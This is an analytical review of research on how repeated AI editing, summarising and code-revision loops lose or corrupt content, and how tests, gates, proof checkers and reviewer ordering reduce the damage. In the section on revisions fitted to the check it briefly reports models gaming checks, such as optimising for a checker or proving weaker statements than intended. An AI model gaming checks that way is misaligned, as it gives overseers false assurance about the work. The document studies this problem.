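| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 0 |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. A short trial would have predicted these results poorly, because GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were nearly 16 points apart after 20.

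Python programs were the main exception. 17 of the 19 models kept a score of at least 98 on them, the level at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for such work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose. They also did better on local edits than on edits that reorganised a whole document, though the type of edit explained little of the variation in scores.

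Most of the damage came from large single failures rather than an accumulation of small copying slips, as in the ledger example. Laban and colleagues counted a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip as a critical failure, and such failures accounted for over 80% of the loss for every model. Better models had fewer critical failures, and had them later. Only 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had one in the first two interactions, but 38.1% had at least one by the twentieth. Someone who stopped checking after finding no errors in the first few edits could easily have missed a later failure.

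The type of damage also changed as models improved. Missing content accounted for about 70% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only roughly a quarter for the Claude 4.6 models. The rest came from content that was still there but wrong. Altered amounts in a ledger of the right length are much harder for a person to spot than a ledger that has shrunk by half.

### Tools, longer files and irrelevant documents

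Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running Python code, so the models could edit a file by running a program instead of retyping it. All four did worse with the tools than without them. Their final scores fell by about 6 points on average, with GPT-5.4 dropping from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT-4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4.

Even with tools, the models often wrote out whole files, as they would have done without them. GPT-4.1 made 75% of its edits this way and only 10% by running code, while GPT-5.4 divided its edits about equally between the two methods. With the tools, the models also processed two to five times as much input. They had no search-and-replace command, so changing one line without retyping the file required writing a program. We can therefore conclude little from this result about editors that have such a command. Even those editors would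 struggle with some of these tasks, such as splitting a ledger, which requires moving every entry.

Longer documents were damaged more. In a separate test on five kinds of document, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 after two interactions on files of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1 on files of about 10,000. By the end of the test, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9, so the gap had grown from 7 points to more than 31. Many offices have documents longer than 10,000 tokens.

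Irrelevant documents had a similar delayed effect. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two interactions but by 6.3 points after 20. Across the four models compared, the final improvement was about 3 to 8 points. Giving an AI editor every file in a project folder may therefore do harm that is hard to notice after a single edit.

### Why the loss slows down

At a constant rate of loss, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have kept $0.968^{10}$, or about 72%, of the content after 20 interactions. It actually kept 80.9%, and the other models in the table also kept more than a constant rate would predict. Since nobody asked for corrections here, this slowdown in loss probably has a different cause from the one in the simple model, where accuracy levels off at the ceiling because a reviewer fixes some errors.

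One likely reason the losses slowed is that the edits began to repeat. Each set of documents had about seven pairs of edits on average, so most runs had started to reuse them by the eighth round trip. Gemini's score stayed close to the constant-rate prediction for six round trips (83.9, against a predicted 82.3) and then fell by only 1.3 points over the last three. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 make the same pair of edits ten times, it finished with 87.1, compared with 66.9 when the edits varied. The losses in the main experiment would probably have been larger if every document had had ten different pairs of edits.

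Averaging over different documents can produce the same pattern. Suppose three-quarters of the documents never lose anything, while the rest lose 12.8% of their remaining content on every round trip. On average, documents then keep 96.8% of their content after one round trip, as they did with Gemini, and 81% after ten. The average loss slows because the vulnerable documents have less left to lose, even though they still lose the same share each time. Similarly, fix rates fell in the program-repair experiments because the easy errors were fixed first.

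A document can keep degrading even after the rate of loss slows. When the researchers extended the experiment to 100 interactions by repeating the same edits, GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 58.7 after 100.

### Damage that a model judge misses

Writing a comparison program for every kind of document is laborious, so a company might instead have a language model check that nothing has gone missing. Laban and colleagues tested this on a sample of 9,851 reconstructed documents. GPT-5.4 compared each document with its original and rated how closely their meanings matched on a scale from 0 to 100. The rank correlation between its ratings and the programs' scores was 0.63.

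Many of these comparisons were easy because the new version was much shorter or longer than the original. Among the roughly 4,600 where the lengths were within about 20%, the correlation was only 0.47, so the ratings accounted for about 22% of the variation in the damage. Simple measures of overlap in wording, which cost nothing to run, had correlations of around 0.40.

Model judges also tended to err in the more dangerous direction, often giving high ratings to documents that looked like the original but contained serious mistakes. The best editing models mostly corrupt content and delete relatively little, so much of their damage is probably the kind that the judges rated least accurately.

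This comparison treats the programs' scores as the truth, but the programs can miss things too. A model that had to list every difference between two versions might do better than one that gives a single rating. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a model's general impression that two documents mean the same thing.

### What the test leaves out

These edits are transformations, such as sorting, splitting and converting, and the model is never asked to find and correct errors. DELEGATE-52 therefore measures the damage from an editing pass but not the benefit of a reviewer's corrections. A review layer could damage some content on every pass and still improve the document overall.

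Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 96.8% of the content in its first round trip, or about 98.4% per interaction. By a rough calculation, a reviewer who spoiled 1.6% of the right items on each pass and fixed 30% of the wrong ones would have an accuracy ceiling of about 95%. At GPT-5.4's rate of damage, the ceiling would be about 91%.

Ordinary review may also be gentler than these edits. A proofreader seldom has to split a document into several files and reassemble it. When GPT-5.5 repeatedly polished abstracts, its edits soon became very small. But the models in DELEGATE-52 sometimes carried out only part of an instruction, which makes an edit easier to reverse. A model judge classified about one step in six as incomplete in this way, so the scores may understate the damage complete edits would have done.

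Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* responds to discussion of the researchers' paper. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and says that production systems can reduce the damage through checks, specialised tools and human oversight. It also says that the simple set of tools used in the research does not represent such systems. These are fair objections to using the 25% figure as a forecast for a commercial product, but the note gives no measurements from production systems, so it doesn't show how much of the damage such systems prevent.

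The tested version of GPT-4o had a final score of 14.7, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. The newest model in the test dates from March 2026, so GPT-6 and the other leading systems of late 2026 probably do better, perhaps considerably.

However, better editing tools have not removed the problem. *DocOps* (2026), a test of AI agents on complex office documents, found that agents often completed a local edit but broke formulas, styles, bookmarks or protected content elsewhere in the file. Even more often, they accepted a result that looked right without checking whether it worked.

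A tool that replaces only one passage guarantees that the rest of the text stays the same, but sometimes other passages need to change too. If an editor corrects a figure in a table and leaves the old figure in the summary, the document contradicts itself. *LEDGER* deals with this by mapping which parts of a document depend on one another and giving the model only the relevant ones. *RevGuard* (2026) instead limits in advance what an edit may change, which makes it a kind of gate.

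### Programs that became less secure

Unlike the tasks in DELEGATE-52, a request for improvement gives a model a reason to alter the content, and the changes can do a different kind of harm. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with ten short C and Java programs for sensitive jobs such as storing passwords and checking users' permissions. Automatic analysis and expert review had found no security flaws in any of them.

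GPT-4o then rewrote each program ten times, starting each round from its previous version, with no human intervention between rounds. The researchers did this with four kinds of request, which produced 400 versions. After every round, they looked for flaws with several analysis tools and by hand, and found 387 distinct ones.

| Request | Flaws found | Critical flaws | Flaws per starting program |
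|---|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 | 15.8 |
| Make it more efficient | 124 | 37 | 12.4 |
| Improve it (no details) | 67 | 14 | 6.7 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 | 3.8 |

The average version contained 2.1 flaws in the earliest rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. (The paper also reports a 37.6% increase in critical flaws after five rounds, but the original programs had no flaws, so it isn't clear what the increase is relative to.)

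Some of the flaws came from removing protections that looked like unnecessary work. In one chain, where the request was for efficiency, GPT-4o's first round of edits removed the checks that kept a program within its allotted memory. By the seventh round, it had written its own memory system, which could use memory after releasing it. In another chain, where the request was for general improvement, GPT-4o simplified a database query by removing the part that stopped attackers from inserting their own commands.

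Asking GPT-4o for better security made the program more secure overall in only 27% of the rounds with that request. Most of these were in rounds one to three, when it added missing checks and better error handling. Later changes outweighed these gains. GPT-4o replaced standard encryption functions with its own versions, added layers of protection that did not fit together properly, and used methods that experts now consider unsafe. It seems to have kept trying to strengthen the program after it had run out of useful changes.

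The design makes decline almost inevitable because the programs start with no known flaws, so edits can't reduce the number. This is the extreme case of the break-even condition, in which a reviewer can only do harm. The experiment therefore can't show whether ten rounds would improve an ordinary program that starts with several flaws. Adding features also adds code, which can contain new mistakes even if the old code stays intact. Shukla and colleagues found that more complex versions tended to have more flaws, with a correlation of 0.64.

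The study also tested only ten programs and one model, GPT-4o, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. GPT-4o was among the weakest models in DELEGATE-52, and current models write much better code. The security requests are still the most instructive part of the study, because security got worse even though the model was asked to improve it.

### Facts that disappear in retelling

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one original news story, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrecked a passing car. In the version at the end of a chain through Thai, a small car received compensation after hitting a rock and causing an explosion.

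The damage depended heavily on how hard each step was. Llama 3.1 8B lost facts several times as fast when translating through Thai as through French, where the losses were slight. In the most complex chain, two models took turns translating each text through four other languages before returning it to English. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, only about 5% of the statements in the text still agreed with the original.

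Mixing models did not reliably help. When Llama and the weaker Mistral 7B shared the work of translating through Thai, the results fell between those of the two models working alone. The mixed chain did slightly worse than either model alone when translating through French. No reviewer compared the text with the original, so the second model was just another source of errors.

The models preserved more facts when their instructions were more precise and when their output was less random. With almost no randomness, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. These models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the speed of the decline is a poor guide to how current systems would perform. But the models also lost facts when told to rephrase English texts while preserving the full meaning, a task much closer to ordinary editing.

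*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tracked 26 details in a 195-word news story about library renovations. Each copy of the model received the previous message and passed on "the important parts". Across 100 chains of 100 steps, an average of 8.8 details (34%) survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The story shrank to about 50 words.

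The name of the city remained in every chain, and the cost of the project usually did too. Quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt mostly disappeared within a few steps. In the original, a councilman who opposed the plan argued that the budget was likely to increase. A reader of the final version would probably learn the planned cost but not that anyone doubted it.

The instruction explains much of this loss, because a model told to pass on only the important parts should leave things out. The experiment is therefore better evidence about chains of summaries than about chains of careful edits. Still, many AI workflows contain unplanned chains of summaries, for example when one model summarises a report for a second, which then briefs a third.

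The strength of a claim can change even when all the facts remain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to paraphrase single sentences from radiology reports and scientific papers. In one example, a report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature of a scan, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

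Belem and colleagues used a language model to make these comparisons and checked it against 129 people. The model's judgements agreed with the average human view better than a typical individual's did. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Removing random variation had protected facts in the translation chains, but here it made changes in certainty more common, so a setting that prevents one kind of damage may worsen another.

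Ghafouri and Ferrara found a slightly different pattern when they passed on ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very cautious to absurdly confident. The cautious versions became firmer and the overconfident ones milder, so that all ten ended up at nearly the same moderate level of certainty. Both studies suggest that carefully hedged writing, common in medicine and science, will tend to lose some of its caution.

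People who read only the final version may not notice the damage. Ghafouri and Ferrara showed some participants the original texts and others versions that had passed through 100 steps. Participants rated the relayed texts as more credible and more polished, but remembered fewer of the facts. A reviewer at the end of a long chain therefore needs the original text as well as the latest version.

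## Review loops with tests, tools and new evidence

Much of the damage in long chains went unnoticed because no later step compared the new version with anything outside it. A failed test or a search result allows that comparison and can raise the fix rate by showing where a fault is. A gate that uses this evidence to block harmful changes also raises the keep rate.

### How evidence and gates move the ceiling

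The reviewer in the first worked example has a keep rate of 0.95 and a fix rate of 0.30. Suppose that fix rate comes from noticing half of the errors and correctly repairing 60% of those. If failed tests reveal every error, the fix rate doubles to 0.60 and the ceiling rises from 0.857 to 0.923.

A gate leaves the reviewer's skill alone and controls which changes survive. A perfect gate accepts a new version only if it is at least as good as the current one. If $Q_t$ is the quality after $t$ rounds and $R_{t+1}$ is the quality of the next proposed revision, then

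$$Q_{t+1} = \max(Q_t, R_{t+1}) \ge Q_t.$$

Quality can stall but it cannot fall, however bad the reviewer is.

How much the gate checks at once still matters. In the manual with 950 right statements out of 1,000, this reviewer fixes 15 statements and breaks about 47. A perfect gate that had to accept or reject the whole manual would reject the new version and lose the 15 fixes. If it checked each statement separately, it would keep only the fixes and raise accuracy to 0.965.

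Real gates make mistakes in both directions. Let $g$ be the probability that the gate accepts a change that fixes an error, and $b$ the probability that it accepts a change that spoils something right. The fix rate is then $gf$ and the spoiling rate is $b(1-k)$, so the ceiling becomes

$$C = \frac{gf}{gf + b(1-k)}.$$

At this ceiling, the odds that an item is right are $g/b$ times what they would be without the gate. A gate that accepts good and bad changes equally often therefore leaves the ceiling unchanged and only slows the process.

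Suppose the gate accepts 90% of the fixes and 20% of the harmful changes. The table compares this gate with a perfect one and with having no gate.

| | Draft | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 3 passes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak draft, no gate | 0.700 | 0.755 | 0.791 | 0.814 | 0.857 |
| Weak draft, imperfect gate | 0.700 | 0.774 | 0.827 | 0.866 | 0.964 |
| Weak draft, perfect gate | 0.700 | 0.790 | 0.853 | 0.897 | 1 |
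| Strong draft, no gate | 0.950 | 0.918 | 0.896 | 0.883 | 0.857 |
| Strong draft, imperfect gate | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.964 |
| Strong draft, perfect gate | 0.950 | 0.965 | 0.976 | 0.983 | 1 |

On the first pass over the strong draft, the imperfect gate lets through about 13 fixes and 9 harmful changes, so the manual gains about 4 correct statements instead of losing about 32. But a draft that started with accuracy above 0.964 would still get worse.

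Retries weaken an imperfect gate because each one gives a harmful change another chance to pass. If the gate passes each harmful change with probability $b = 0.2$ and its mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of five harmful attempts passes is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. A gate that works well for single revisions may therefore work badly in a loop that continues until something passes.

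### What each round of searching added

New evidence can also improve a chain without a pass-or-fail test. In *TableSeek*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find the one table out of 637 that could answer a question. The tables had inconsistent column names and formats. The model writes search terms, and a program ranks the tables by the share of those terms each contains. The model then sees the headings and some matching rows of the top-ranked tables, and either selects a table or writes new search terms.

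One question was about the publication dates of certain books. The model first searched for "book_identifier" and "language_identifier", which did not match the tables. The candidate tables it saw had columns called "book_id" and "language_id", so it searched for those names instead and found the right table.

The table shows the percentage of the 209 questions for which the right table ranked first, using four open models. Round 0 is the first search.

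| Round | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-Z1 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.1 | 30.6 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 1 | 30.1 | 34.9 | 20.6 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 35.9 | 20.6 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 34.0 | 35.9 | 21.0 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 21.5 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 22.0 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

Qwen3-30B went from 42 questions to 63 in the first round and reached 82 by the seventh. GLM-Z1 went from 13 to 43 in the first round, then gained only four over the next seven rounds. Two runs of Qwen3-30B differed by up to four questions at the same round, so small changes between rounds could be chance. Qwen3-30B's gain of 19 questions after the first round is probably too large to be chance.

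When a model first sees real tables, it learns the collection's naming conventions. A later round adds new information only if the revised search returns tables or columns the model hasn't seen. GLM-Z1 had the worst opening searches, so it may have had the most to learn from the first tables it saw and then found little new in later rounds.

Tian and colleagues conclude from Qwen3-30B's steady rise that each round supplied new, usable information. But an extra round is also an extra guess, and a model might improve just by trying more search terms. Their other tests help to separate these explanations. They counted how often the system tried to answer from the right table at any point in its search:

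| What Qwen3-30B could do | Right table tried |
|---|---|
| Search once, with no refinement | 26.8% |
| Reconsider the first candidates, but not search again | 27.8% |
| Search again, seeing only the matching rows | 44.0% |
| Search again, seeing the tables' structure | 50.7% |

Reconsidering the same candidates produced only two more correct answers out of 209 questions, a result similar to that of the self-revision experiments in which a model saw nothing new. Searching again produced most of the improvement, and seeing how the tables were organised added another 14 correct answers.

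The system also checks whether the selected table contains enough evidence before answering, and if not, it tries another. This check sometimes rejects the right table. The system tried the right table for 106 questions but moved on from it in 16 cases, so it used that table for the final answer on only 90.

With a weaker model, a better first search might achieve as much as this refinement. With Qwen3-30B, the full system's answers scored 0.361, against 0.317 for a conventional method that ranked the tables once with specialised models, and that difference could be due to chance. With the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, the scores were 0.592 and 0.359, so the loop clearly helped.

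### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a gate can be nearly perfect. A proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in such a language, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. Here $b$ is practically zero, so repeated attempts do no harm.

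If attempts at a proof were independent and each had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one valid proof would be 40% after ten attempts and 99.4% after 100. But real attempts usually depend on one another. In Arimbur's program-repair experiment, each round fixed a smaller share of the remaining failures, and the same is likely to happen when a model keeps returning to a hard step in a proof.

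When the coding agent Claude Code was new, it could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed a human "project manager", according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. More recent models need much less guidance. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude largely autonomously wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof.

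A near-perfect gate is valuable for a proof this long. If a model had a 99.99% chance of proving each intermediate theorem correctly and nobody checked the results, the chance that all 29,500 proofs were correct would be only about 5%.

A checker can also protect work that passes between models. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) asked Claude to formalise a recent result in financial mathematics, giving it a live view of the proof assistant Isabelle. Claude Fable 5 worked until it reached its usage limit, and then Claude Opus 5 continued from the unfinished proof and Fable's notes and plans. The proof was finished after three weeks and more than 100,000 lines. Most of Traytel's prompts simply encouraged Claude to keep going. Because Isabelle checks each step, a mistake in Fable's plans could waste Opus's time but could not put an invalid step into the finished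 proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. While working on the proofs, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and it patched some of them before completing the proof. Trying to prove that a program was safe therefore produced evidence of faults, and only proofs that passed the proof checker were accepted. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), so no human reviewer could realistically have read them all.

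### Checks that cover only part of the goal

A proof checker establishes that a proof is valid, but someone still has to decide whether it proves the right thing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the library proofs cover 239 small test programs and assume inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of a computer. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (conditions the programmer wrote into the code). A library that opened a compressed file and returned the wrong contents could still satisfy such a proof if no assertion checked the contents.

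*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the same point about a test by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 translate some of Anthropic's own code into formal languages, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but argue that finding them doesn't show the rest of the code is correct. They think that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that this still takes expertise, but the point holds for any checked proof.

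Even when a test is reliable, quality can fall in the parts of the work it doesn't cover. Suppose tests cover 80% of a program's requirements, and the draft meets 90% of the covered requirements and 90% of the uncovered ones. In each round, the model repairs half of the faults in the covered requirements, and a gate prevents new ones there. Among the uncovered requirements, the model breaks 5% of those that were met and fixes 5% of those that weren't.

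| Requirements met | Draft | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by tests | 90.0% | 95.0% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Not covered | 90.0% | 86.0% | 79.2% | 73.6% | 63.9% |
| All | 90.0% | 93.2% | 94.8% | 94.5% | 92.8% |

The test results keep improving, but after the third round the program as a whole gets worse. If the model had not changed the parts the tests don't cover, the program would have reached 98%.

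Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, found signs of this in real code. They used 24 short Python and Java programs for jobs such as handling passwords and querying databases, each with its own tests. In a first experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the programs for ten rounds with no gate, in 96 chains. A scanner for known kinds of security flaw found more of them at the end than at the start in 43.7% of the chains. The figure was 52.8% when GPT-4o was asked to add features and 28.6% when it was asked to improve security. (These percentages are best read as approximate, because they don't correspond to whole numbers of chains if each of the four kinds of request had 24.) Shukla and colleagues had also found that GPT-4o could make code less secure when asked to improve its security.

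A second experiment compared several safeguards using a smaller model, GPT-5-Nano. The scanner now counted only serious flaws. Claude Opus 4.5, which played no part in accepting revisions, looked for security problems that the scanner could not recognise. The table shows the percentage of chains that ended with more problems than they started with.

| Safeguard | Flaws the scanner found | Hidden problems |
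|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Self-criticism before rewriting | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Gate using tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Gate using the scanner | 0% | 20.8% |
| Gate using tests and the scanner | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full system with fixed constraints | 0% | 2.1% |

The zeros are guaranteed because those gates reject any revision that raises the scanner's count. The hidden problems show what such a gate can miss. In one case, when asked to simplify some code, the model deleted a function that checked users' input. The scanner reported nothing because the database queries were still in a safe form.

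The full system lists features to preserve in each revision, such as input validation and permission checks. A revision must keep the most important of these, pass the program's tests, add no flaws that the scanner can detect and stay within a limit on the number of lines changed. If no attempt meets all these conditions, the system keeps the earlier version.

The percentages are consistent with 96 chains in each condition. If so, hidden problems increased in 12 chains with no safeguard, 20 with the scanner gate and 2 with the full system. The difference between 12 and 20 could easily be chance, so it is only weak evidence that the scanner gate made things worse. The fall to 2 is more convincing, although the results were judged by another language model, which was checking for the kind of damage the constraints were designed to prevent.

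The protection also reduced the amount of work completed. In a related comparison, the full system completed 77% of the requested changes, while the model without gates completed all of them. A company that measured only security would miss this difference.

### Revisions fitted to the check

Chen and colleagues report that the model added or deleted 71,348 lines in total with the scanner gate and 71,998 with no safeguard. These figures don't support their suggestion that passing the scan led the model to treat its code as safe and attempt larger changes.

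Selection could increase hidden damage even if the gate didn't change which revisions the model proposes. Suppose 70% of proposed revisions are harmless, 20% contain a flaw the scanner detects and 10% contain one it misses. If the gate rejects the visible flaws and the model retries until a revision passes, 10 out of every 80 accepted revisions contain a hidden flaw. That is 12.5%, compared with 10% without the gate. Blocking the visible flaws greatly reduces total damage, but over ten rounds the chance of accepting at least one hidden flaw rises from 65% to 74%.

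A model that optimizes for the check can raise its score without doing the real task any better, as in *SpecBench*. In formal mathematics, the easiest way to satisfy a checker is to prove a weaker statement than the one intended. Traytel, whose field is not financial mathematics, chose not to assess the mathematical side of Claude's work. Someone who knows the subject therefore needs to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original theorem, but doesn't have to read all 100,000 lines.

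### Correct feedback that a model cannot use

Good evidence doesn't help if the model can't act on it. In TableSeek, Qwen3-4B, like the other models, could look at real tables after every search, but its success rate barely changed over eight rounds. Its searches may have returned less useful tables, so this result alone doesn't show that it ignored good evidence.

Another test by Tian and colleagues removes that doubt, at least for the final step of answering. They gave each model the right table and scored its answer from 0 to 1. Qwen3-30B scored 0.734, compared with 0.014 when it had no table, so the evidence was essential. Qwen3-4B scored only 0.270 with the same tables, so better searches could not make up for its weakness in answering.

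Feedback that a model can use makes a large difference. When Chen and colleagues' full set of checks rejected a revision, the model succeeded on a retry only 23% of the time. The researchers then added an agent that turned rejected attempts into general lessons, such as not to delete functions whose names contain "validate". With this agent, retries succeeded 53% of the time, and the share of revisions rejected fell from 52% to 39%. It isn't clear how much information the model received about each rejection without the agent, so the gain may come partly from receiving any explanation at all.

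Even with the lessons, almost half of the retries failed. Some models get stuck, like those in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* that wrote the same wrong program ten times despite failing the tests. After a few failures, a loop can return to the last accepted version and pass the problem to a different model or a person.

### Work with no general check

Many faults produce nothing that an automatic test can recognise. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns software that breaks implicit rules about how it should behave. For example, an online shop might let a customer claim the same refund twice. The program would run normally and use memory correctly, so a tool that looks for crashes would miss the fault.

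The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. This is encouraging for detection, but a model may be wrong when it reports that a rule has been broken. A loop that relies on such reports needs an estimate of the model's false alarm rate, as it would for any other reviewer.

A developer can sometimes turn an implicit rule into a test. For example, once someone writes down that total refunds may never exceed the original payment, a program can check every revision against that rule. Chen and colleagues' constraints do something similar for security features.

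Such rules seldom exist for essays, plans and strategic advice. A program could confirm that every figure in a market report matches the source spreadsheet, but it could not check whether the recommendation is sensible. Letting the loop correct only the figures is safer than letting it rewrite the whole report each time one is wrong.

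## Arranging reviewers: order, independence and cost

When no test can check the work, a lot depends on how an organisation arranges its reviewers. It has to decide who reviews last, whether reviewers should see one another's changes, and when another review is no longer worth its cost.

### Who should go last

*Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025, *Management Science*) models a chain of decision-makers who each correct some errors and add others. The best order depends on each decision-maker's rate of correcting errors divided by their rate of making new ones, and whoever has the highest ratio should go last.

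For two reviewers, the rule follows from the recurrence in the simple model. Let $e = 1-k$ be the probability that a reviewer spoils a right item. Reviewer A turns an accuracy of $a$ into $f_A + (1-e_A-f_A)\,a$, and reviewer B does the same with B's own rates. Working out the final accuracy for both orders and subtracting gives

$$a_{A\text{ then }B} - a_{B\text{ then }A} = f_B\,e_A - f_A\,e_B.$$

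So B should follow A exactly when

$$\frac{f_B}{e_B} > \frac{f_A}{e_A}.$$

The draft's accuracy cancels out, so the best order is the same for weak and strong drafts. A reviewer's ceiling, $f/(f+e)$, rises with the same ratio, so the rule puts the reviewer with the highest ceiling last.

Suppose A is the reviewer from the first worked example, with a fix rate of 0.30 and a new-error rate of 0.05. B is more cautious, with rates of 0.10 and 0.01. The ratio of fix rate to new-error rate is 6 for A and 10 for B, so B should go last. Starting from a draft with an accuracy of 0.700, A raises accuracy to 0.755 and B then raises it to 0.772. In the opposite order, B raises it to 0.723 and A then raises it to 0.770. In a manual with 1,000 statements, the better order leaves about two more statements correct.

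Even in the best order, B improves the manual by a net 17 statements, compared with 55 for A. Zhong points out that the final layer may not be the one that removes the most errors, because its main job is to avoid adding new ones, which no one will correct.

Order matters more when one reviewer is aggressive and the other is competent and careful. If A fixes 60% of errors and spoils 10% of correct statements, while B fixes 30% and spoils 0.5%, putting B last leaves 27 more correct statements per 1,000 than putting A last. But the rule can't be used to decide whether either reviewer is worth having. With the original pair, even the better order lowers a draft's accuracy from 0.950 to 0.917, so the company should leave that draft alone.

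Few experiments reverse the order of two reviewers. The closest evidence comes from chains where one participant writes and the next revises. In the translation experiments by Tan and colleagues, DeepSeek's revisions of Qwen's drafts scored higher than Qwen's revisions of DeepSeek's. In the estimation experiments by Mayer and colleagues, mixed pairs did better when the expert went second. These results agree with the rule, but they don't test the ratio, because in both cases the better reviser was also better at the task overall.

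The comparison of Gemini with human editors at Google suggests that the ratio can also depend on who wrote the draft. A company would therefore need to measure each reviewer on the kind of text that reviewer will receive.

Zhong's model also implies that people in early positions should put in less effort and concentrate on correcting errors, while people in later positions should put in more and concentrate on avoiding new ones. An editorial office could apply this by asking the first editor to change anything doubtful and the last editor to change only what is clearly wrong. According to *Optimal Integration*, AI's ability to generate content makes it more likely that AI should go last, which would save human effort but risk letting made-up content through. An organisation may still want a person to go last for the sake of accountability rather than accuracy.

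### Chains and votes in theory

An organisation can collect several independent answers and take the most common one, instead of passing one answer along a chain. Suppose a model gets 70% of yes/no questions right and a revision costs as much as a new answer. The table compares two kinds of vote with a chain that has the rates from the first worked example.

| Model calls | Revision chain | Vote, independent errors | Vote, shared errors |
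|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.791 | 0.784 | 0.709 |
| 5 | 0.829 | 0.837 | 0.703 |
| 9 | 0.852 | 0.901 | 0.689 |

If every answer has an independent 70% chance of being right, voting overtakes the chain at five calls and keeps improving, while the chain approaches its ceiling of 0.857. In the last column, the model has a 95% chance of being right on half the questions and a 45% chance on the other half. More votes then make the vote more likely to choose a wrong answer on the hard questions, and overall accuracy eventually falls. Voting can only work on questions where the model's most likely answer is right.

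### Votes against debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether a group of models answers more accurately if it debates a question before voting. Five copies of a model first answered independently. In each round of debate, every copy received the others' latest answers and could change its own. The group voted at the end. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense.

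| | One answer | Vote without debate | Vote after 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

The vote without debate was more accurate on average and used five model calls, while two rounds of debate used fifteen. Debate was more accurate on some individual tests, including common-sense questions with Qwen. The worst design had a central agent combine the answers in each round. With Llama, it scored 56.7% after five rounds, lower than the score for a single answer.

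Choi and colleagues explain the weak results with a model of belief. Suppose an agent's confidence $p$ in the right answer carries the weight of $n$ earlier observations, and it now sees $m$ answers from colleagues who are each right with the same probability $p$. Its expected new confidence is

$$\frac{np+mp}{n+m}=p.$$

Debate can make an individual agent more or less confident, but the average change is zero, which makes confidence a martingale. Debate also makes the agents' answers more alike, so their errors are less independent and a vote taken afterwards cancels fewer of them.

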